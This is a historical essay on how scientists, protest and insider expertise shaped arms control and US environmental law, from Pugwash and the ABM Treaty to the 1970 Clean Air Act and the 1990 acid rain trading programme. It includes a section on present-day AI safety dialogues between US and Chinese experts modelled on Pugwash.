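### Would Soviet leaders have signed anyway?

Evangelista argues that the scientists made an important difference. They had the necessary contacts, Soviet leaders began to use the stability argument while the scientists were making it, and he thinks no other motive was strong enough to explain the change. But there is hardly any record of a scientist putting the case directly to a Soviet leader, perhaps only because of Soviet secrecy. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) lists the privacy of the conferences among the obstacles to research, and governments still keep many of the relevant papers classified.

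Some of the best surviving evidence comes from the participants. According to a draft report to the heads of the Soviet Academy in September 1972, several Pugwash proposals were later negotiated officially and helped governments to write treaties. The draft, which Evangelista found in Millionshchikov's papers, lists six agreements, including the ABM Treaty. It is valuable because its author wrote it within months of that treaty, for readers who knew the Soviet system. But Millionshchikov was a leading member of Pugwash and had every reason to tell his superiors that fifteen years of foreign conferences had been worthwhile.

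*Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, in Physics Today, describes a letter in which a group of Soviet scientists gave a similar account to the Federation of American Scientists in the 1980s. They recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet colleagues that missile defences would be futile and counterproductive. The writers had a motive for reminding the Americans of this, since they wanted American scientists to oppose President Reagan's plans for missile defence. Still, both sides remember the same lesson, and the claim that Pugwash and the smaller meetings changed the minds of some Soviet scientists is well supported.

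It is harder to show that the leaders needed those scientists. American officials made the same argument at Glassboro and again during the treaty talks, so Moscow would have heard it anyway. Soviet leaders may also have repeated it because the Americans wanted to hear it. Soviet strategy was already moving from striking first towards deterrence during the 1960s, for reasons that had a lot to do with the Soviet military and probably little to do with Pugwash.

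Soviet leaders had other motives. Adler notes that they wanted recognition as equals, hoped for better relations with the West, expected to save money they could spend on civilians, and thought the Americans were ahead in technology. These motives explain why Brezhnev wanted an agreement with Nixon, but not fully why he agreed to give up most missile defence, which the Soviet government had valued highly a few years earlier.

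Doubts about the technology could explain that. If Soviet leaders had concluded that their ABMs would not work, they would have lost almost nothing by agreeing to a ban, and could have signed it without caring about strategic stability. Evangelista believes that some of them were still optimistic, but the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Some of the pessimism in Moscow may also have come from the scientists' meetings, since American physicists had been telling their Soviet colleagues since 1964 that missile defence would fail.

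Pugwash explains very little about why the United States signed the treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration sought disarmament, stability and an advantage over the Soviet Union in the ABM negotiations. Nixon also faced opposition at home, where the Senate had split evenly in 1969 over funding his ABM system. Scientists contributed to that opposition. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured missile defence, complained that about 90 percent of the scientists who usually spoke in public on defence were against it. They made their case in testimony to Congress and in the press, separately from Pugwash's private talks with Soviet scientists.

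Pugwash probably made a treaty with strict ABM limits somewhat more likely, because it gave Soviet leaders trusted advisers who already favoured one. The treaty did less good than the scientists had hoped. Neither country was close to building an effective national shield in 1972, and the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing fast after the treaty. The treaty's main achievement may have been to get the superpowers used to negotiating about their nuclear forces.

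### The test ban and public fear

Public pressure played a much larger part in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. People feared fallout in their food and their children's bodies, and they could demand an end to the tests without understanding nuclear strategy. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* says the "Ban the Bomb" marches were a major impetus for the treaty. It adds that no independent peace movement influenced policy in the Soviet Union, where the only route was private access to leaders.

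Pugwash gave scientists an early place to compare their data on fallout. Its most specific contribution was on how to detect underground nuclear tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. American and Soviet scientists at its 1962 conference in London supported using sealed, automatic seismic stations, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. But the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow alongside the stations. They settled for a treaty that left underground testing legal, so the stations were no longer necessary. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also given both leaders a strong reason to reach some agreement quickly.

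### Dialogues about AI

People who worry about advanced AI have deliberately copied Pugwash, mostly to bring together experts from the United States and China. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives advice to organizers of private meetings where experts, mainly technical ones, discuss the danger that people could lose control of very capable AI systems. The advice is based on Pugwash, other scientific meetings, and handbooks on Track II dialogue.

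Several of Guest and colleagues' recommendations are meant to avoid Pugwash's mistakes. Eaton's money damaged Pugwash's reputation, so they advise taking funds only from donors whom neither country regards as partisan. The Johnson administration kept its distance from Pugwash for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with Communist stooges. They therefore suggest considering whether to keep some participants' names from the public, and inviting people from other countries so that the meetings look less like private deals between Americans and Chinese. They also recommend that participants be free to use what they hear but never reveal who said it. Finally, everyone should understand that a participant may have little influence over their employer, so that people don't feel betrayed when a company ignores what its scientist said.

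The report lists three ways such a dialogue could do harm. Talking about very powerful AI might make participants keener to build it. Attending could ruin the reputations of people who care about safety if others see them as helping an adversary. Participants might also reveal technical knowledge that helps a rival build more capable systems. To prevent this, Guest and colleagues advise organizers to keep to conceptual questions and avoid technical specifics. Yet they also want technical discussions, because scientists find it easier to cooperate on problems with clear answers. This conflict was less of a problem for Pugwash on missile defence, because an American could explain why decoys defeat interceptors without helping anyone build a better interceptor.

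The best-known meetings of this kind are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, helped convene the first in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists called for "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Later meetings in Venice and Shanghai produced further joint statements. Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the think tank report, went on to lead the organization that runs the dialogues.

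On 13 July 2026 Pugwash brought 20 specialists to Rome to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. Its summary, *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (Pugwash, 2026), proposes several layers of rules instead of one treaty, because private companies develop much of the technology and it has so many uses. The workshop also favoured early agreement that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, even if nobody can yet verify compliance. Over the next three days Pugwash helped run a larger gathering on Vatican property near Rome. According to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, the gathering ended with a public declaration of six principles. This makes it more like the 1955 manifesto than the private talks on missile defence.

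In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, published in the magazine *Arms Control Today*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) ask whether this is AI's "Pugwash" moment. They describe a conference in California in April 2026 where more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and American weapons laboratories discussed nuclear and biological risks. The organizers then released seven principles, and they plan a second conference for April 2027. Shaw and colleagues say that several leading AI companies and a number of states have endorsed continuing the process. But endorsing more meetings commits them to little, and Shaw and colleagues work for the centre that organizes the process. They also report that diplomats removed every mention of AI from the draft text of the 2026 review conference on the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and that the conference still failed to agree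 on a final document.

There is no public evidence that any of these dialogues has changed American or Chinese policy. The closest candidate is a November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Experts from both countries had discussed military AI in unofficial talks for several years. But American and Chinese officials had also held direct talks about AI that May, and the United States had already adopted the policy for its own forces in 2022. At most, the unofficial talks may have helped persuade China to endorse the same policy publicly.

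Three years is a short time to expect results, since the ABM Treaty came eight years after the Udaipur paper. Influence on Chinese leaders would also be hard for outsiders to see. But Evangelista gives two reasons to expect less from such meetings today. In 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss these subjects, whereas Chinese and American experts already have many contacts, so one more meeting adds less. He also doesn't know whether Chinese scientists have the access to their leaders that Millionshchikov had, or whether those leaders would take their advice against the wishes of the security establishment.

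## Did mass protest or insider expertise produce the environmental laws of the 1970s?

Public pressure best explains why Congress passed so many strict environmental laws in the early 1970s, while advisers and congressional aides designed the clauses that made them effective. The Pugwash scientists had to persuade a few Soviet leaders in private, but American environmentalists had millions of supporters, and politicians competed for their votes. Even so, a professor whom few of those supporters had heard of proposed one of the period's most influential clauses a year before the first Earth Day, when roughly one American in ten took part in rallies, lessons and clean-ups.

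### From *Silent Spring* to the Endangered Species Act

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) warned a wide audience about pesticides. Congress passed air pollution laws in 1963, 1965 and 1967, but they left most regulation to the states. Congress moved faster after an oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1969 | Santa Barbara oil spill |
| 1 January 1970 | President Nixon signs the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) |
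| 22 April 1970 | First Earth Day |
| 31 December 1970 | Nixon signs the Clean Air Act amendments |
| October 1972 | Congress passes the Clean Water Act over Nixon's veto |
| December 1973 | Nixon signs the Endangered Species Act |

Nixon signed NEPA sixteen weeks before the first Earth Day, so Earth Day can't have caused it, but public pressure may still have helped. Senator Henry Jackson, the bill's sponsor, called it a response to the concerns of the nation's youth when he presented the final version in December 1969. Daniel Dreyfus and Helen Ingram, in *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1985), describe much less public interest. Dreyfus was one of the two Jackson aides who drafted the act's key section. He and Ingram write that people were then fighting over particular dams, forests and rivers, and did not yet see these as parts of one problem. Both accounts could be true, since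 a senator can notice a growing mood among students before it becomes a national issue.

Earth Day was partly the work of an insider. Gaylord Nelson, a Democratic senator, conceived it in 1969 to force the environment into national politics. A small central office sent out materials, and about 2,000 colleges and 10,000 high schools organized their own events.

### Lynton Caldwell's clause

In the late 1960s Jackson, who chaired the Senate's Interior Committee, wanted an expert on environmental policy but had no money to pay one. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Addressing the Quiet Crisis*, he asked the Conservation Foundation, a private organization, to cover the cost. The foundation hired Lynton Caldwell, a professor at Indiana University who had been arguing since 1963 that governments should treat the environment as a single subject of policy.

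Jackson's first bill, in February 1969, did little more than fund research and create a Council on Environmental Quality to advise the president. At the bill's only Senate hearing, on 16 April, Caldwell said that a "mere statement of desirable outcomes" would not be enough. He wanted an "action-forcing" measure that would make federal agencies evaluate the environmental effects of their proposals.

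Jackson liked the idea because he expected resistance from the executive branch. Nixon's officials had opposed the bill at the hearing, so the new council might get little support from the president. Dreyfus and his colleague William Van Ness therefore wrote a duty for every agency into the bill. They had in mind the existing procedure for dams and other water projects, which let rival agencies and the states comment on a plan before it went ahead. Agencies always have more proposals than money, so the drafters reasoned that officials would drop those with the worst environmental record. They expected the threat of lawsuits to keep agencies honest.

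In their version, the responsible official had to make a formal "finding" that the agency had studied the damage and that other national goals justified it. Senator Edmund Muskie, who chaired the subcommittee on air and water pollution, did not trust agencies to police themselves. After long and bitter negotiations, Jackson agreed to replace the finding with a "detailed statement", which became the environmental impact statement. The agency had to consult environmental agencies on the statement and publish it, which gave outsiders a document to challenge in court.

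Hardly anyone noticed the clause. The Senate passed the bill in July without significant debate, and later arguments were mostly about the council and which committees would lose jurisdiction. House negotiators added the words "to the fullest extent possible" as a qualification. Nobody in the White House saw how much the clause could do, and Nixon signed the law on New Year's Day, a day with little other news.

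The first impact statements were feeble. Dreyfus and Ingram mention an eight-page typed statement for a road across Alaska and a three-page statement for dredging in the Great Lakes. Then Earth Day made the environment a national cause, donors paid for lawyers, and the council told agencies to produce complete documents. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled against the Atomic Energy Commission in the *Calvert Cliffs* case and read the law's phrase "to the fullest extent possible" as a demanding standard rather than a loophole.

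Dreyfus helped draft the law, so he had good reason to credit insiders. But he and Ingram say the law achieved more than its sponsors intended, and they attribute this largely to people outside government, which makes their account more believable. Caldwell and the aides supplied a legal tool that protesters had not asked for, but without the movement many agencies would probably have kept filing eight-page statements.

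### Muskie, Nixon and the 90 percent cut

Muskie came to work on pollution because Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, put him on an unpopular committee as a punishment for his independence. Daniels, Follett and Davis quote his first reaction in *The Making of the Clean Air Act*: "Air? What the hell do I care about air coming from Maine?" By 1970 he was known as "Mr. Clean" and was the leading Democratic contender for the 1972 presidential election.

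Nixon told his adviser John Whitaker not to try to "out-clean" Muskie, because it could not be done, but he wanted a share of the credit. In February 1970 he sent Congress a 37-point programme that included national air quality standards. Muskie, who had warned in 1968 against a "straitjacket of Federal standards", had to catch up with a Republican president, and he introduced a tougher bill in March.

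In May a task force sponsored by Ralph Nader, a consumer campaigner known for attacking car makers, published a 548-page report on air pollution that questioned Muskie's commitment. Ken Hechler, a congressman who usually supported Nader, called the criticism "unwarranted, unjustified and unfair", according to the Congressional Record. The task force also criticized President Nixon, saying he had jumped aboard the environmental bandwagon, which it called "the cheapest ride in town", according to Salon's *Nixon's environmental bandwagon* (2016).

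Muskie's subcommittee rewrote the bill that summer. A December 1969 draft had told regulators to consider whether emission limits were technically feasible. The new version dropped this and required 1975 cars to emit 90 percent less than 1970 models. General Motors wrote to Muskie in September that this "simply is not technologically possible" in the time allowed (Congressional Record, 1970). The Senate passed the bill 73 to 0. Nixon signed it on December 31 and did not invite Muskie to the ceremony.

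The law professor E. Donald Elliott and two co-authors described a "politicians' dilemma" in which Nixon and Muskie would each have preferred a milder law, but neither could propose one without letting the other win the voters who cared about pollution. Each therefore kept proposing stricter rules. This kind of competition only happens if many voters care. Muskie had chaired the same subcommittee in 1967, facing the same industry, and had produced a much weaker law. The biggest changes between the two laws were public attention and the coming election, so they explain the strictness of the second law better than expertise does.

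Nader's report probably contributed, since the strictest language came after it. It is hard to say how much, because Muskie had already begun raising his demands and had his own grievance against the car companies. In 1969 they had settled a government lawsuit accusing them of conspiring for more than a decade to hold back pollution controls. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), recalled that Muskie was convinced the companies had lied to him.

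Ahlers regards the 1970 Clean Air Act as the product of gradual growth in federal power since 1955. That could explain why Congress acted, but not why it suddenly demanded a 90 percent cut in car emissions within five years. Johnston (2014) argues in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* that heavily industrial states wanted national standards because they would impose costs on less developed competitors. If that had been the main motive, senators from the less developed states would probably have objected, but none voted against the bill. Perhaps they didn't dare to, but that would also suggest that public opinion influenced the vote.

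Senators and their aides, not protesters, worked out the details in closed meetings. They wrote deadlines that officials could not ignore, made each state plan how it would reach the national standards, and required the federal government to step in if a state failed. Daniels and colleagues report that lobbyists had little influence on these talks, though this account comes mainly from the staff who took part.

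General Motors was partly right. In April 1973 Ruckelshaus gave the companies another year, and Congress later postponed the full cuts until the start of the 1980s. But by the 1975 model year, most new American cars had catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. The impossible deadline probably brought them into use sooner than a feasible one would have.

Nixon's interest faded along with Muskie's prospects. Muskie's campaign collapsed in the spring of 1972, and that October Nixon vetoed the Clean Water Act. This fits the idea that Nixon had been competing for votes, although the bill was very expensive and he gave that as his reason.

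### Counting protests and laws

The sociologist Jon Agnone tried to measure the effect of protest over a longer period by comparing the number of environmental protests in the *New York Times* index with the number of environmental laws Congress passed each year. The University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004) describes his early results, which covered 406 laws from 1960 to 1994. Each additional protest in a year was associated with about 2.2 percent more laws. Party control and election timing mattered far more. A bill was 75 percent more likely to pass when Democrats controlled both houses, and more than 200 percent more likely in a congressional election year.

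The 2007 published version of Agnone's study extended the data to 1998 and put the effect at 1.2 percent per protest. It also found that public opinion had more influence when protest was high, because protest drew legislators' attention to what voters already thought. In Grist's *Where does our power originate*, an advocate concluded that the $150 million a year American groups and foundations were spending on climate communications and advocacy would have no measurable influence on policy. Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for protests, still cites Agnone's finding in its *CEF Literature Review* (2026).

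The data are a weak basis for concluding that protest produced the laws. They cover only 39 years, and both protests and laws were most common in the 1970s, so anything else that peaked in that decade could produce the same pattern. Protest may also be partly a result of institutional activity. *Cross-Cutting Influences of Environmental Protest and Legislation* (Olzak and Soule, 2009) found that protest rose after such activity had increased.

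Agnone also co-wrote a study that found a more limited effect, *Where and How Do Movements Matter* (Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy, 2006). It examined congressional hearings and laws separately for the years 1961 to 1990. The study found that the movement's activities led to more hearings, but it found no direct effect on the number of laws, even when political conditions were favourable. More hearings were associated with more laws, as was the combination of high levels of protest and insider work. The history of NEPA and the Clean Air Act fits these findings better than the claim that only protest matters.

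### Rain on Earth Day

A place with a big Earth Day rally probably cared about the environment already, so a simple comparison of places with large and small rallies would prove little. Hungerman and Moorthy (2021), in *Every Day is Earth Day*, got around this by using the weather. Rain keeps people at home and ruins outdoor events, but it should have nothing to do with how green a town was beforehand. In outline, their model was

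outcome in a community = a + φ × (rain there on 22 April 1970) + controls + region effect + year effect + error.

In surveys from 1977 to 1993, people who had been under 20 in 1970 and lived in places where it had rained on Earth Day that year were less supportive of environmental spending. Four extra millimetres of rain lowered their support by about 0.05 points on a three-point scale, or 0.08 standard deviations. There was little sign of an effect on older people. Places with more rain that day also had more carbon monoxide in the air over the next two decades, and more babies born with congenital abnormalities in the 1980s.

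Hungerman and Moorthy found that rain on other days in April 1970 generally predicted nothing, and neither did rain on 22 April in later years, when few people celebrated Earth Day. This makes it less likely that their results simply reflect other differences between rainy and dry places.

The evidence is weakest on attendance. In a survey of 1,300 young adults, four millimetres of rain lowered the share who reported joining a protest in 1970 by just under one percentage point. If rain changed the views of only the people it kept away, each would have had to move about five points on a scale from one to three, where the largest possible move is two. Rain may have affected more people than this, however. Only 48 people in the survey reported any protest that year, so it must have missed most of the clean-ups and school events, and rain could also have made the day worse for everyone who did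 attend. But without better attendance figures, it is hard to know how a little rain could have had such lasting effects.

The study also can't show whether Earth Day helped pass the Clean Air Act, because it compares American communities with one another and a federal law applies to all of them. It does suggest that mass mobilization can change the opinions of a generation of schoolchildren, an effect that a count of laws would miss.

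### Lawyers with foundation money

Environmental lawsuits were rare before 1970 and usually concerned famous places, such as Storm King Mountain on the Hudson River, where a power plant was planned. The Ford Foundation and other donors then began funding environmental law groups, including the Natural Resources Defense Council, which young Yale graduates and New York lawyers founded in 1970. NEPA's drafters had expected some lawsuits, but Dreyfus and Ingram write that nobody foresaw that there would be money and talent for hundreds of cases, many of purely local interest.

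The Clean Air Act made such work easier by letting citizens sue polluters, and also the EPA if it failed to do something the law required. The Natural Resources Defense Council used this right to sue the EPA over lead. A court ruled in 1976 that the agency had to set a national limit for lead in the air, and it then did so.

The Endangered Species Act shows how much a lawsuit can achieve with a few words of a statute. Only four members of the House voted against the final bill in 1973, when many members were presumably thinking of eagles and whales. The Act barred federal agencies from putting the survival of a listed species at risk. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that this required stopping a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to save a small fish, the snail darter. Congress exempted the dam the following year.

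These victories also had drawbacks. Dreyfus and Ingram complain that campaigners used impact statements to reopen disputes they had already lost, and that agencies assigned their best people to defending old decisions. The statements grew from a few pages to several volumes. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies over what an impact statement must contain. The ruling weakened Caldwell's clause, which owed most of its power to earlier court decisions.

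### How the environment became partisan

The environmental laws of the 1970s had support from both parties. The average one passed the Senate by 76 votes to 5 and the House by 331 to 30, according to a count that Daniels and colleagues cite. President Reagan's administration weakened enforcement in the 1980s, but Congress still gave the subject a good deal of attention. By the time a climate bill failed in 2010, the parties were far apart on environmental policy.

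Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues in *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* that the partisan split over environmentalism was not inevitable. He points out that environmentalism was bipartisan in the 1980s and still is in parts of Europe and East Asia. He thinks the split grew out of choices people made around the time the movement's attention shifted from local pollution to climate change. Climate campaigners allied themselves with Al Gore, a rising Democrat, and did not look for equivalent allies among rising Republicans.

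Two defeats then made matters worse. In 1993 President Clinton proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels, known as the BTU tax. It targeted energy in general instead of greenhouse gases and exempted favoured industries. In 1997 his administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty whose basic terms the whole Senate had already rejected. Heninger thinks that badly designed proposals like these gave opponents something to rally against.

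He also thinks environmentalists gave up on Republicans too early. In 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted scepticism about climate change, so there was still time to win allies at the others. Gore could have made his 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* with a Republican such as John McCain or Arnold Schwarzenegger.

Heninger wrote this for people in AI safety, which he compares to environmentalism in the 1960s. His main advice is to build relationships with politicians, staff and think tanks in both parties, and to maintain them even after the parties begin to split on the issue. He also advises against taking positions on unrelated issues, since fewer people will agree with a movement about everything than about one thing. Local campaigns can help because they produce alliances across party lines. He advises campaigners to be honest about uncertainty and to keep factual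 claims separate from policy recommendations.

*Friends or Foes*, a study of more than 12,000 environmental bills in Congress from 1973 to 1996, offers some support for the advice about allies. It found that bills did better when their sponsors had environmental voting records close to the middle of Congress. But moderate sponsors may also write milder bills, which would pass more easily whoever proposed them.

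One objection to Heninger's argument is that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks drove the split, regardless of what environmentalists did. Heninger accepts that these groups also made choices, and calls theirs "more blameworthy". He concentrates on environmentalists because other movements can copy or avoid what they did, but cannot control their own opponents. That is a sensible reason for his focus, but it does not show that his advice would have worked. McCain sponsored climate bills in the 2000s, and his party moved away from him. Even if Gore had found a Republican partner, companies that stood to lose billions would have had reason to fund opposition. Conservative hostility to environmentalism also predates the climate issue. A dissertation by Orford (2021) traces it from 1945 to 1981 and includes the conservative response to the first Earth Day.

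The comparison with Europe and East Asia is better evidence that a split was avoidable, but those countries differ from the United States in many other ways, such as their party systems and the size of their oil and coal industries. Heninger also warns against learning too much from a single movement. His claims about the harm the split caused are better supported. New laws became much harder to pass, so presidents relied on executive action, which the next president could reverse. The Korea Times (2026) noted that by April 2026 the EPA had lost its legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases.

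## How did emissions trading get from economics papers to the 1990 acid rain law?

Emissions trading became law in 1990 because its supporters had a detailed plan for cutting acid rain cheaply when a new president and a new Senate leader both wanted a bill. Public demand explains why Congress acted on acid rain, but not why it chose emissions trading. The 1970 Clean Air Act and its first amendments mostly limited what each source could emit or required specific equipment. Under emissions trading, also called cap and trade, the government instead limits total pollution, issues permits for that amount and lets companies buy and sell them. Economists had published the idea by 1968.

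### A market in permits

Ronald Coase's "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) appeared in the journal that Aaron Director edited at Chicago's law school. It treated pollution as a conflict over rights. Suppose a factory's smoke does $500 of damage to the laundry next door, and a filter would cost $300. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory will buy the filter rather than pay for the damage. If the factory has a right to emit smoke, the laundry can pay it between $300 and $500 to install the filter. The factory installs the filter in both cases, and the law determines only who pays for it.

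This works only if bargaining is cheap, and Coase stressed that it often isn't. The owners of Maine's lakes can't all negotiate with every power plant in Ohio. Thomas Crocker in 1966 and John Dales in 1968 argued that governments should create a market in rights to pollute, Crocker for air and Dales for water. *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012) credits David Montgomery with making the argument rigorous in 1972 by proving how such a market would reach a pollution limit at the lowest cost.

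Suppose plants A and B each emit 10,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year, and together they must cut 10,000 tons. Removing a ton costs A $200 and B $600. If each has to cut 5,000 tons, A spends $1 million and B spends $3 million, for a total of $4 million. Under a trading system, the government could give each plant 5,000 permits, each allowing one ton of emissions. A then eliminates all its emissions for $2 million and sells its permits to B, which keeps emitting 10,000 tons. Total emissions still fall by 10,000 tons, at half the cost. Both plants gain at any permit price between $200 and $600, and the government doesn't need to know either plant's costs.

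Montgomery also showed that the starting distribution of permits doesn't affect which plants cut emissions. It only moves money between the plants, as in the example if permits sell for $400.

| Who receives the 10,000 permits | A's net cost | B's net cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to each | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
| All to A | −$2 million (a profit) | $4 million | $2 million |
| All to B | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |

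A legislator can therefore use permits to win votes without making the emissions cut smaller or more expensive. This depends on trading being easy. The simple version of the market also counts every ton as equally harmful, wherever it is emitted.

### Small trials and a long stalemate

The EPA began allowing limited trades in the 1970s. Under its "bubble" policy, a power plant could exceed the target at one smokestack as long as its total emissions fell. *Crossing the Aisle to Cleaner Air* (McCauley, Barron and Coleman, 2008) quotes an EPA official's view that such schemes "simply added flexibility" to the existing rules. In the mid-1980s the agency went further and let refineries trade rights to put lead in petrol while it phased lead out. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) estimates that lead trading saved about $250 million a year compared with conventional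 regulation.

Acid rain was a much bigger problem. It came mainly from sulfur dioxide that coal-burning power plants released, and it damaged lakes and forests in the Northeast and Canada. Earlier clean air rules had made it worse, because utilities met local standards by building more than 400 tall smokestacks, from which the gas could travel hundreds of miles.

Dozens of states and the Canadian government wanted limits, and environmental groups had settled on a target: a cut of 10 million tons a year. But members of Congress introduced more than 70 acid rain bills before 1989 and passed none. The Midwest would have paid for most of the cuts, while the Northeast would have received most of the benefit. President Reagan and many Democrats from coal states opposed new controls. The Senate Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, represented West Virginia, which mined high-sulfur coal.

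### Project 88

Unlike most environmental groups, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) employed economists. Its president, Fred Krupp, remembered the leader of another group calling economics "an advanced form of brain disease". In November 1986, Krupp wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that environmentalists should work with business. C. Boyden Gray, an aide to Vice President George H. W. Bush who had worked on the lead phase-out, called him that day and invited him to lunch at the White House.

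Project 88 began in May 1988 among friends of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF). Senators Tim Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, and John Heinz, a Pennsylvania Republican, had gone to school together, and their wives both sat on EDF's board. The senators wanted to give the presidential candidates better environmental ideas to debate. Foundations gave $100,000, and the senators hired Robert Stavins, an economist who had worked at EDF before earning a doctorate at Harvard.

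Stavins finished a first draft in less than eight weeks because he could ask specialists to summarize ideas that academics had been developing for two decades. The draft proposed market methods for acid rain and for other problems ranging from water supply to hazardous waste. The senators' staff then removed or softened proposals that would have embarrassed either senator. Heinz still accepted a plan that encouraged power plants to switch from his state's high-sulfur coal to western coal.

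McCauley and colleagues write that Project 88 would count as a failure if judged as an attempt to influence the campaign debate. Its influence came after Bush won. Gray brought Stavins and Krupp to the White House before the inauguration. He also recruited Richard Stewart as the Justice Department's top environmental lawyer. Stewart was a law professor who favoured emissions trading and had chaired EDF's board. EDF then helped the White House design the trading system. Other leading environmental groups disliked market methods, and some thought it immoral to let companies pay to pollute.

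### The bargain over permits

Bush sent Congress his clean air bill in July 1989. By then George Mitchell had replaced Byrd as Senate majority leader. Mitchell's home state of Maine was among those that acid rain had harmed most. He needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and could not get them all from Democrats, so he had to negotiate with the White House. Bush told him he would not sign a clean air bill that cost more than about $20 billion a year.

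Permits helped win over the Midwest. The law gave them to power plants for free, mostly by a formula based on past fuel use, and members of Congress fought for extra permits for plants in their districts. The total number of permits stayed fixed, so the extra ones did not increase overall pollution. Congress and the administration judged it politically impossible to auction the permits, which would have made utilities pay for their remaining emissions as well as for the cuts. The Senate passed the bill by 89 votes to 11 and the House by 401 to 21, and Bush signed the final version on 15 November 1990.

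### What the insiders added

Bush promised to act because the public wanted it. In the summer of 1988 he was behind in the polls, and his advisers wanted to attract suburban voters in states such as New Jersey. On 31 August, five weeks before Heinz and Wirth released Project 88, he promised to cut sulfur dioxide by "millions of tons". The two biggest obstacles then disappeared for other reasons, when Bush succeeded Reagan and Mitchell succeeded Byrd. Congress would probably have passed some acid rain law around 1990 even if nobody had thought of trading.

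The insiders made that law cheaper to comply with and easier to pass. They may also have made it stricter. Officials chose the target partly by looking for the point beyond which further emissions cuts became much more expensive, so a cheaper method could justify a larger cut. EDF contributed its reputation as well as its economists. Several former Bush aides told a Harvard workshop in 2011 that Congress would not have accepted trading without an environmental group's support.

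The same people in the White House might have reached the same policy without Project 88. According to his deputy, Gray had asked budget officials to study sulfur dioxide trading while he was still working for the vice president. Bush also preferred market methods and had overseen a review of costly regulations under Reagan. Project 88 brought the idea bipartisan sponsors and a good deal of press coverage, which probably helped.

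Much of this history comes from people who took part in it. Stavins co-wrote the paper with Chan and colleagues and the one with Schmalensee, and the Heinz family's foundations were partners in the case study of Project 88. In *How economics solved acid rain*, the Environmental Defense Fund writes "We devised a cap-and-trade approach", though Crocker and Dales had proposed the method more than twenty years earlier.

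### How well it worked

The law was meant to cut yearly sulfur dioxide emissions to 10 million tons below their 1980 level. It covered the 263 dirtiest generating units from 1995 and almost all fossil-fuel plants from 2000. Emissions from power plants fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although the plants generated 25 percent more electricity from coal. Emissions reached the final cap of 8.95 million tons in 2007.

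The cuts cost far less than predicted. In 1990 the EPA expected the programme to cost $6.1 billion a year by 2010, and the utilities' trade association predicted $7.5 billion. By 1998 two research organizations put the figure at $1.7 billion and $1.1 billion.

This difference does not measure what trading saved, because coal had also become cheaper. Laws of 1976 and 1980 let railroads set their own rates, and the cost of shipping low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Emissions at the plants the programme later covered were falling before it began. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to rail deregulation and two-thirds to the programme. More than half of the first 263 units complied mainly by switching to or blending in low-sulfur coal. If Congress had required every plant to install scrubbers,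 which remove sulfur from the exhaust, the plants would have had little reason to switch.

But a simple limit on each plant's emission rate would also have let plants change coal, without any trading. In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) modelled how 761 coal-fired units chose between scrubbers and different coals in 2002, then what the same units would have done under such a limit, set uniformly to produce the same total emissions. They estimated that trading saved about $200 million that year. Earlier studies had predicted yearly savings of $784 million and $1.92 billion once the programme was fully running.

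The researchers consider $200 million a lower bound. The plants were using bought and saved permits to emit 40 percent more than their own permits for the year allowed, so the limit was still fairly loose and there was less to gain from trading. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of saving permits for later years.

Trading also changed where the pollution came out. Sellers were more often in thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi and buyers in the Midwest and East, where more people breathed the fine particles that sulfur dioxide forms. Chan, Chupp and colleagues estimate that this raised health damage in 2002 by $2.1 billion, or 1.8 percent of the total, compared with every plant keeping to its own permits. Damage was still slightly lower than it would have been under the uniform standard. They warn against subtracting the $2.1 billion from the $200 million, because the first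 figure covers every plant in the programme and the second only 761 units. A system that required more permits for a ton released upwind of a large city could have avoided some of the harm.

The cut itself was worth much more than either figure. Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates of $59 billion to $116 billion a year in benefits, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95 percent of the benefit came from better health, which was not why Congress had acted. Most of the benefit therefore came from the cap, which environmental groups had demanded for years, and much less came from the trading economists had added. The economists deserve more of the credit if trading persuaded Bush and Congress to accept such a deep cut, but nobody has measured that.

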